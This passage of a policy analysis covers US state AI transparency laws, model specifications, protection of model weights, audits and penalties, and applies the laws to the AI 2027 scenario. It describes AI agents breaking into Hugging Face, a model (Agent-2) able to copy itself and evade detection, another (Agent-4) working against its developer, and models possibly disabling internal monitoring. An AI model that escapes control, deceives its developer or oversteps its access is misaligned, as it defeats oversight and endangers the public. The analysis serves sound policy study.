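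If the company made no such promise, an employee who finds the page would have a much harder time reporting it. The page may be alarming, but to report it as a danger under SB 53, a covered employee would have to connect it to a catastrophic risk. A chief executive who used the model to win lawsuits, manipulate an election or take over the government without bloodshed might not cause enough deaths, injuries or property damage for the risk to count as catastrophic.

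A duty to publish specifications would make the employee's position much simpler, because leaving out the page would itself be a violation and California's general whistleblower law would protect any employee who reported it, whatever their job. But the duty would have to cover models in internal use and any standing instructions that serve as a specification. If it covered only released models, the company could comply by publishing the January document.

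Companies also have good reasons to use models that don't follow the public specification. OpenAI turned off safeguards to measure how well its agents could hack, and a model that refuses to attack anything would be useless for that test. A sensible rule would let a company keep such versions if it disclosed what they are for, who can use them and whether it logs their conversations. Kastner's scenario ends by tentatively suggesting that the law could go beyond disclosure and require all sufficiently powerful models, including internal ones, to follow the specification. The chief executive would then have no unrestricted model to help him. This requirement would need an exception for closely monitored tests.

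### What companies publish now

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide things for themselves, and treat those they affect with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It also revised the chain of command and retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

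Ball and Kokotajlo cited Anthropic's published constitution as an example in October 2024, and the Institute for Progress still listed it as public in August 2026.

Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. Its main aim is to keep superintelligence under meaningful human control. It is meant to guide model development from 2027 on (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so readers can learn little from it about the models Microsoft offers today.

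xAI's record shows how voluntary publication can fail. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" incident of May 2025, which it attributed to an unauthorized change at about 3:15 in the morning, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports. Two months later Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. An explanation posted from Grok's account blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noticed that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published, in a passage that the technology writer John Gruber (2025) quoted. Willison blamed the company's manual process and recommended that it publish every change automatically.

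### Would a legal duty help?

The leading companies already publish model specifications, which is one objection to requiring them by law. But the companies could stop at any time, and neither state law makes them cover internal models or explain changes to their specifications. OpenAI has to justify material changes to its safety framework, but it could delete the Model Spec's promise about revenue without giving a reason.

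Another objection is that a specification describes how a company wants its model to behave rather than how the model actually behaves. OpenAI concedes this, and its models may lag behind the latest version of its Model Spec, which usually describes behavior the company hopes to reach within three months. Training can also accidentally teach a model the wrong lesson, or produce good answers for reasons that lead to bad ones in new situations. In March 2026 the Model Spec called for models to keep their actions proportionate and avoid irreversible side effects, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

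A specification can't replace a safety case, which has to give evidence about the model itself. But a company's stated intentions are useful for measuring how far its models fall short of them. OpenAI has published tests that do this for its own models. Outsiders could not write such tests for a company that keeps its specification secret.

The most serious objection is that a legal duty to publish specifications might make them vaguer. OpenAI argues that "be honest" is not enough guidance, and that two readers should usually be able to agree whether an answer breaks a rule. A company's lawyers might well prefer "be honest", because a precise rule is easier to violate. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depended on the wording of one table in OpenAI's safety framework.

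Lawmakers could reduce this danger by penalizing companies for hiding or falsifying a specification, but not for training a model that falls short of it. A company would then have less to fear from being specific. It could still move the awkward details into another document, so the law would have to cover whatever guidance the company actually uses in training. Some vagueness would remain. OpenAI had no legal duty to write the new examples in its specification, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of them have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

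In August 2026 the Institute for Progress called on Congress to require companies to publish their model specifications. It argued that these documents help outsiders understand how a model will behave when it does AI research. The institute reviewed several federal bills on AI transparency and concluded that requiring specifications would take new legislation.

California could require a published model specification without waiting for Congress. The AI Futures Project argues that a mandate in any large market would in practice make companies transparent everywhere, since people in other markets could read the same specification.

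## What must be said about protecting model weights

AI 2027 calls for companies to publish a great deal but also to guard their model weights closely. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the refusals, monitoring and account bans that limit customers. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask how well a company protects its weights and whether anyone has stolen them.

### Why theft matters more when progress is fast

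In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND explained why the weights are a valuable target. A competitor would need computing power, training data and research methods to reproduce them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which might be inferred from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that rate, the $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

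A stolen model that mainly answers customers' questions gives the thief a product that will soon be out of date. If the model can also do AI research, the thief can run thousands of copies of it to develop a successor. Suppose one company is eight months ahead of a foreign rival and its newest model triples the speed of its research. The rival falls further behind every month unless it steals the model. If it does, it has the same automated researchers, and only a shortage of chips may hold it back. In AI 2027, China steals a model called Agent-2 in such a race.

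The temptation to steal model weights may also be growing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, says the company expects this because new data centers give attackers more places to try, and because theft becomes more attractive by comparison as companies stop competitors from training on their models' outputs.

### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's published framework to describe its cybersecurity practices for keeping insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses the same wording for this item but requires detail, so New York's regulator could ask a company that claims to "limit access" how many people have access. Morrison Foerster nevertheless calls the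 two framework duties identical.

The item covers tampering as well as theft, so it applies to an employee who secretly retrains a model to obey them. It also covers the weights of models the company never releases. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including one it calls Model 2, which is stronger than its public models.

The word "unreleased" could describe any weights the company hasn't published, including those of most commercial chatbots, because customers use the model without receiving its weights. It could also mean only the weights of models not yet on sale. The first reading makes more sense, since a thief could do as much damage with the weights of a model on sale as with those of one that isn't, but a company could argue for the second.

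Neither law sets a minimum level of security. Each company must follow the framework it writes, so a precise promise binds it more tightly than a vague one. If a company promises that two people will approve every transfer of weights, and an engineer moves them without that approval, the company has broken its framework and may face a penalty. A competitor that promises only "appropriate safeguards" could let fifty engineers copy the weights freely, and the attorney general would have to prove that this was inappropriate.

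Companies can redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity, which could remove most of the text on protecting model weights. They have to keep the unredacted version, so after a theft an investigator could compare it with what the company actually did. But a company can avoid this comparison by leaving the details out of its framework.

### A scale for comparing companies

RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to withstand.

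| Level | Attackers the company should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The security levels build on 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with guns. RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated which attackers could carry out each attack. Eight attacks were probably infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, so a company's claim to have reached SL4 would depend on less reliable judgments than a claim to have reached SL2.

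A company could use the scale in a single sentence, such as "We protect our strongest internal model at SL3, and are working toward SL4." A legislator could compare that sentence with a competitor's, whereas two lists of security measures are hard to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, so a common scale would be useful. Even specialists now have to guess. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere".

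### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, covers how it protects model weights. In a separate voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic describes these as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

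The voluntary policy also recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level regardless of what others do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Readers could easily mistake the SL4 recommendation for a description of Anthropic's own defenses.

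In its August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is, Anthropic says it designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and government hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and adds that no frontier developer can currently withstand such attackers.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusually useful because it makes clear that the company doesn't claim to be able to stop a determined foreign intelligence service. It is less informative about how well the defenses work against everyone else. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, which slow the copying of very large files, and two-person approval, which stops one bribed employee from acting alone. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so an outsider can't tell whether the two-person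 rule has exceptions.

Because Anthropic names the attackers, readers can also see when it changes the list. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The footnote had previously expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. SB 53 requires companies to describe protections against "internal" parties, but a company can apparently comply by stating which insiders it doesn't expect to stop.

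Critics can also hold a company to its promise when it lists the attackers it will withstand. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay, argued that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic meets that standard, but nobody could have made this argument about a promise of "appropriate security".

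OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties stronger security to its High and Critical levels, so readers know when security should improve. To judge whether that security is good enough, they would also need to know which attackers OpenAI expects to withstand and how its defenses performed in tests.

### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer at a San Francisco company in March 2027 and copies the weights of an unreleased model. The company discovers the theft in June. Nobody has been hurt, and the foreign government is quietly using the model to speed up its own AI research.

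Neither state law requires a company to report stolen weights unless someone dies or is injured, because otherwise the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident. The confidential summaries probably wouldn't mention the theft either. They cover risk from internal use, but this risk comes from how the company stored the model, and the legal definition of catastrophic risk lists "storage" and "use" separately.

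New York's statute leaves a company's duties under other laws in place, and some of those might bring the theft to light.

| Source of the duty | When it would apply | Who would learn what |
|---|---|---|
| State data-breach laws | The thieves also took personal information, such as customers' account details | The people affected learn that their data leaked, but the notice needn't mention the weights |
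| Federal securities rules adopted in 2023 | The developer or its parent company has publicly traded shares, and the theft is material to investors | The public learns of the theft within four business days after the company decides it is material |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer has signed the code | The EU's AI Office learns of a serious breach involving stolen weights within about five days |

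Securities law is the most promising way for the public to learn of a theft. Investors would very likely want to know that a company had lost exclusive control of its most valuable model. But if the thieves took one of several exploratory models, the company could argue that the theft wasn't material because it still had its own copy and hadn't lost a customer. The four-day deadline also starts only when the company decides that the theft is material, though it may not delay that decision unreasonably. And the US attorney general can postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety, which could easily apply to a theft by a foreign state.

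If thieves take only the weights of a privately held developer, none of these duties guarantees that the American public will hear about it. The company could stay silent, although it would risk violating both state laws if it told journalists that its weights were safe. An employee could report the company to California's attorney general if it had broken a security promise in its framework, but if it had kept every promise, there would be no violation to report.

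The company also has to notice the theft before it can report it. RAND found that most advanced intruders remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-funded state hackers had never become public. A reporting rule can at least stop companies from keeping the thefts they detect secret.

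A less serious breach in 2026 shows how long the public may have to wait. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labeling firms had obtained a key to its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the public read about the breach in Anthropic's risk report in August.

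Anthropic itself proposes a stricter rule for theft in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Developers would have to report any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights to a government agency, whether or not anyone is hurt. The report would be due within 15 days of discovering the theft or learning facts that give them a reasonable belief that it happened. Under this rule, the company in San Francisco would have to report in June or early July.

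### How much a description helps an attacker

Companies can publish what their models can do while keeping the weights secret, because weights are easier to protect than knowledge. RAND points out that the weights take up terabytes and that few employees need to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds that someone can pass on a research idea in a brief conversation. This difference supports the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040, which keeps the weights in secure data centers and accepts that most research ideas will leak.

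Companies can fairly object that describing their defenses helps thieves, but how much it helps depends on the level of detail. A list of unmonitored servers would be very useful to an attacker. As rud.is notes, Anthropic withheld the simple ways to disable its internal monitoring from its August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This was sensible because a model might be one of the attackers.

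A security level reveals much less. A foreign intelligence service that reads "SL3" learns that it could probably get in, but it could also learn that by studying the company. Less capable attackers learn that they will probably fail. A company that admitted to being at SL1 might attract more thieves, but its customers and the government would also have a strong reason to demand improvements.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to disclose the details of their defenses only to a government agency. Officials could then compare companies and warn one about a weakness they had seen at another. The AI 2027 authors already want companies to keep the government informed of how well they protect their models. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share everything, but argues that outsiders need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security, because a mistake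 by one security team could harm many people outside the company.

Disclosing security plans only to officials also has problems. An agency that collected every company's plans would become an attractive target for the same spies, and Cal OES is an emergency-management agency with little reason to have specialists in hacking by foreign governments. DFS is better placed, since it already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers. If only officials knew that a company was badly protected, the public couldn't press it to improve, and neither state's law lets officials order it to.

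Anthropic proposes requiring companies to maintain a security program scaled to the damage a theft could do, describe it publicly in general terms, and give the agency detailed documents on request. Companies would also have to test their defenses regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. This division between public and agency disclosure is good, but a company could meet the public requirement by saying only that it has "appropriate safeguards". The proposal would work better if the public description had to include a RAND level or name the attackers the company expects to withstand. New York's office could try to require this under its power to consider further publication rules.

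The same division makes sense for a theft. The agency should hear about it within days, so it can warn other companies and bring in federal investigators. The public could hear a few weeks later, because an early announcement might tell the thieves that the company had noticed them. After that, there is much less reason for secrecy, since the foreign government already knows it has the model.

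## Who checks what the companies say

If a company says it protects its model weights at SL3, outsiders have only its word, as they do for most promises in a safety framework. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff start using it. Publishing that promise is disclosure. Verification means that someone independent of the company reads the test records and confirms that the tests took place. Enforcement means that the state penalizes the company, or makes it change its conduct, if it skipped the tests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a lot of disclosure and allow some enforcement, but provide for very little verification.

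The usual way to verify a company's claims is an audit, in which an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised. In an evaluation, an outsider tests the model instead. The UK AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex by looking for ways around the model's safeguards, but it did not audit OpenAI. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to hire an auditor.

### How the audits disappeared

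Legislators in both states proposed audits and then gave them up.

| Bill or law | Independent audits |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Every year |
| SB 53 after the July 2025 committee amendments | Every year from 2030 |
| SB 53 as enacted | None |
| RAISE Act as introduced in 2025 | Required, with annual reports to the attorney general |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | None |
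| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | None |

Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to require audits, although audits were not his main objection. The working group he then appointed recommended independent assessment. SB 53 still did not require audits until July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection persuaded Senator Wiener to add them. The committee argued that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty.

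Under the July amendments, the company would have given its auditor all the information needed to determine whether the company had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices. The company would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days. The attorney general would have included that summary in a public annual report. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced penalties too.

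The committee also cited New York's RAISE Act, which both houses had just passed, but it was citing an earlier draft. It wrote that the act required independent audits and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not require audits.

The audit requirement stayed in California's bill for less than two months. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gave no other reason. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

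The final law dropped another useful check, with less notice. The July bill required a company to disclose how much access outside evaluators had before a model's release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could comply by naming an evaluator, without mentioning that the evaluator had only three days to test the model and could not publish its findings.

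In New York, Assemblymember Bores originally listed outside review among four things AI companies needed to do. According to MultiState, legislators removed the audit requirement in an amendment before the June 2025 vote, so Governor Hochul's later negotiations did not cause the removal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, attributes it to fierce opposition. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued that compulsory audits would "create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety".

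The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have given officials some means of checking companies' claims. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have obtained a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The company would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Hochul's amendments removed both provisions.

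### Illinois requires them

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that no other US jurisdiction requires this.

The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets competence requirements for auditors and provides for conflict-of-interest screening and publication of their reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state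 level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. Illinois doesn't require them to judge whether those standards are good enough.

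The audits could still help officials in California and New York. A company is likely to use much the same framework in all three states, so an Illinois auditor who finds a broken promise may also have found a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. How much those officials learn will depend on how detailed the published reports are.

### What California and New York can do instead

Cal OES receives and reviews reports, decides whether to forward them, and summarizes them each year. AGORA's copy of SB 53 doesn't expressly let the agency demand a company's internal documents, question employees, test a model or impose a fine. New York's office has more powers under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, but that law doesn't expressly provide for inspections or model tests either.

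| Power under the AI law | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Cal OES may accept federal reporting rules as substitutes | The DFS office may also write any rules needed to implement the law |
| Make companies register | No | Large developers, every two years and after material changes |
| Charge companies for oversight | No | Large developers share the cost |
| Fine a company without suing it | No | $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, after a hearing |
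| Demand internal documents | No express power | No express power, but the office may consider new reporting rules |
| Test a model | No express power | No express power |
| Seek larger penalties in court | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's registration rules show who is responsible for a model, though not whether it is safe. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. It must also name three contacts to receive questions from the office. The statute makes the main contact responsible for receiving them but doesn't expressly require an answer.

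The office could try to close that gap with a rule. It might also add questions to the registration form, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". A company could object that legislators meant ownership and addresses, not test results. But if the office could require a response, a false answer would expose the company to the daily fine.

That fine comes to $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But a company that simply paid it and kept operating in New York would be openly breaking the law.

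The fees may matter more than the fines. If the office costs $6 million a year to run and six large developers pay equal shares, each pays $1 million. The office could then hire people who understand the models without relying entirely on state money that schools and hospitals also need. SB 53 doesn't provide Cal OES with income from fees.

California has something to build on, since one contributor to the report by Ziosi and colleagues now works at Cal OES. But they write that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. They also describe "trust but verify" as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. That is a generous description of SB 53, because the law gives a Cal OES official who doubts a company's summary no express power to ask for the full assessment.

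The attorneys general can do more because they can also use powers from outside the AI laws. Alabama, for example, subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. A state that sues a company can also ask the court to order the company to hand over evidence. Requests without legal force are less effective. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, "to little avail" according to Mission Local.

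An attorney general usually investigates after something has gone wrong or somebody has complained, while an auditor comes every year, even to companies nobody suspects.

### What a violation costs

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed three levels of penalty for SB 53. A company that published a report late by mistake, without endangering anyone, would have had 30 days to correct the problem before facing a penalty. Penalties would have been higher for a company that knowingly broke the law or unknowingly created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The highest penalties were for companies that knowingly created such a danger.

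Under California's final law, which has no penalty levels, a court sets the penalty according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million in September. New York's amendments cut its limits by the same proportion, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Neither statute specifies how to count violations. If a company failed to send five quarterly summaries of the risk from its internal use of models, and each missing summary counted separately, it could owe up to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. If a court treated them as a single violation, the limit would be $1 million in either state.

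For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 53 minutes of revenue. Even the original California maximum would have been less than nine hours of revenue. A delayed model launch could easily cost such a company more, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to explain itself under oath, which its executives may fear more than the fine.

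New York's June 2025 bill would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order requiring a company to do something or stop doing it. A judge could have ordered a company to run tests it had skipped. The penalties section of the current law lists only monetary penalties, although the law preserves remedies under other laws.

These penalties deter a company only if it expects to get caught. At the hearing on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. She was not accusing any particular company. The public can see whether a company has posted a framework on its website, but finding out whether the company follows it is harder. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that had tried to add audits, and without them neither she nor Cal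 OES had a reliable way to check.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with that warning, because the Midas Project based it on documents that OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had not disclosed its safeguards for internal use, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence.

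### Checking by permission

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents after the Hugging Face intrusion. No law gave the two organizations a right to see anything, so they had to accept OpenAI's terms.

Mission Local describes those terms. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to investigate:

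- how effective the safeguards related to the incident had been
- how far the company's security had failed
- how well the company had investigated the incident and fixed the problem

The investigators could therefore study the agents' actions but not whether OpenAI had done its job. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought their report was good but said it hardly covered the company's organizational failures. He wanted to know when OpenAI had learned of the problem and why it had apparently carried on as usual.

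Accepting these terms was still better than having no inquiry. The investigators corrected parts of OpenAI's account, and officials in California had no comparable findings. A company is also more likely to open its records if it can keep some subjects off limits. But it will tend to exclude the subjects that could embarrass it most, and it can refuse the next inquiry altogether.

An auditor with a legal right of access would probably have asked about many of the excluded subjects. Incident response, internal use and internal governance belong in a framework under SB 53, so the auditor could have compared what OpenAI promised with what it did in May, even if the company maintained that the intrusion was not a critical safety incident.

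But a routine audit might not have found what METR and Redwood found. An auditor checking whether a company kept its monitoring promises may never read thousands of agents' records closely enough to work out what the agents were trying to do. That takes time and technical skill, and a law requiring only a yearly compliance audit wouldn't guarantee either.

### Are audits worth requiring?

Audits are most useful for finding unreported failures. A company might promise to assess every model before using it extensively, then use twelve models that way in a year. An auditor who asks for the list of models and the twelve assessments might receive only nine assessments. Without the audit, nobody outside the company would have known that three were missing, and an employee who noticed might have been too frightened to report it.

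Commenters on the California working group's draft report worried that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. Outside evaluators also had trouble getting access to the models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed audits until 2030 because of these concerns, but argued that the state should help the auditing market grow rather than wait for it to develop.

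The shortage of auditors is only a partial objection to requiring audits. METR counted only twelve companies with published safety policies, so even a national requirement might mean about a dozen audits a year. Much of the work would be comparing companies' records with their promises, as in the example of the missing assessments, and experienced auditors from other industries could learn to do it. Judging whether an assessment was any good is much harder, and too few auditors can do that.

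The EU's code of practice deals with a similar problem by allowing exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluations of the most advanced models. According to CSIS, a company can skip the evaluations if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable experts. A state could borrow the second exception for the hardest parts of an audit and still require the record checks.

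Having so few clients could also make auditors reluctant to criticize them. An auditing firm with four AI companies as customers may lose a quarter of its AI business by writing one harsh report. Illinois screens auditors for conflicts of interest, but the company still hires the auditor. If New York ever adopted audits, it could avoid this problem more easily, because the RAISE Act will make large developers pay for the office's oversight from 2027. The office could choose the auditors and bill the companies.

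If an audit cost $3 million, it would take 0.6% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.03% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Staff would also need time to answer questions. The security risk is more serious, because an auditor who can see sensitive records is another person a spy could bribe. Auditors seldom need the model weights to check whether a company kept its promises, so the company could withhold them.

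A company could pass every audit and still be dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that under SB 53 a company could in effect say that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. An auditor could only confirm that the company was doing almost nothing. A competitor that made twenty demanding promises and broke two might look worse. Audits could therefore encourage companies to promise less, much as reporting rules can encourage them to assess less.

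California's July amendments would have reduced this problem by having auditors judge whether the safety protocol was clear. An auditor reading OpenAI's framework in advance might have noticed the ambiguous table behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But a clear protocol can still be inadequate. To find out whether a company's precautions are good enough, somebody has to examine its reasons for thinking they are, which a published safety case would allow.

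These objections are good reasons to design audits carefully and expect only moderate benefits, but not to leave audits out, since SB 53 relies so heavily on companies following plans they wrote themselves. Delaying the technical parts would have addressed the concern about supply better than removing the whole requirement.

### The White House accord

The federal government has since obtained a promise of audits without passing a law. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026)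 describes in *What's In A Name?* as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

If six companies can find auditors within about three months of signing, it is harder to argue that California had to wait until 2030. But hiring an auditor is only a first step, and the companies are due to take it a month before the minimum standards arrive. An auditor hired in December may therefore not yet know what to check the companies against.

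The accord covers more of the country than the Illinois law and starts a year earlier, but it is much easier to abandon. If a large developer in Illinois refuses an audit in 2028, the attorney general can take it to court. If one of the six companies misses the December deadline, the president can criticize it or perhaps withhold favors, but breaking a voluntary commitment does not by itself carry a legal penalty. A later administration could also lose interest in the accord. The accord includes only the companies that signed it, while the Illinois duty applies to every large frontier developer the law covers.

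State law could make parts of the promise binding. If a company writes into its published framework that an outside auditor will check its safety practices every year, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it to follow through. If it falsely tells the public that auditors have approved its management of catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could sue it for making a misleading statement. New York's attorney general could do the same once the RAISE Act takes effect.

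## The AI 2027 scenario run through the two laws

The main events of *AI 2027* take place between January and October 2027, which would also be the RAISE Act's first ten months in force. Applying both laws to these events shows what OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, would have to disclose, to whom and when.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls this kind of test **scenario scrutiny**. Someone who proposes a policy writes down a plausible course of events in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. If they can't, the proposal has a flaw that an abstract argument would have hidden.

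The group's example adds a liability law to the AI 2027 scenario. By September, OpenBrain is using a model it may not be able to trust, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company risks losing control of the model if it continues and losing the race if it stops. A possible lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The group accepts that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem, but the policy's supporters should still ask how likely it is that a situation will arise where it would help. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are modest policies in this sense.

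*AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science office, leaves British government action out of its five futures so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. AI 2027 came out before either state law passed, so a reader can add both laws to it in the same way.

### What OpenBrain would have to file

OpenBrain, the AI company in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, qualifies as a large frontier developer. Its public model of late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, ten times the compute threshold, and its 2026 revenue is $35 billion, seventy times the revenue threshold.

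Suppose OpenBrain obeys both laws but does nothing more. It sends the states its summaries of the risks from using its models internally on the last day of each quarter. In its published framework, it promises to assess each major new model it uses internally but sets no deadline.

New York's law is less certain to apply because of its territorial limit. OpenBrain's staff work in San Francisco. But its data centers are spread across the country, according to the scenario's footnotes, which Manuel reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum. The table assumes that one of these data centers is in New York and runs the internal models.

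| Event in 2027 | Duty | Recipient and deadline | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the safety team finds that Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped | Summary, if the finding counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES and DFS, 31 March | No date, because OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 |
| February: China steals Agent-2's weights | None, because the theft injures nobody | Nobody | No date |
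| March: Agent-3 automates coding | Summary of any assessment of the risk from using it | Cal OES and DFS, 30 June if the assessment takes until then | No date for Agent-3 itself |
| July: OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini | Transparency report | OpenBrain's website, by the time of release | July |
| September: staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company | Incident report, if the evidence meets the deception category; summary of any assessment | Incident report: DFS within 72 hours, Cal OES within 15 days. Summary: both, 30 September | No date, except perhaps an anonymous mention in a yearly report from January 2028 |
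| October: an insider leaks the evidence | None | Nobody | October, from the *New York Times* |

The only disclosure to the public that either law clearly requires during these ten months is the report on Agent-3-mini.

### Agent-2 and Agent-3

The safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain could leave this out of its summary on the grounds that it only measures capability. A regulator would have good grounds to object, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 are about to start work as researchers.

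Even if OpenBrain sends a summary on 31 March, it will be out of date. China will have had the model for weeks. OpenBrain also updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the version the safety team tested in January will no longer be in use.

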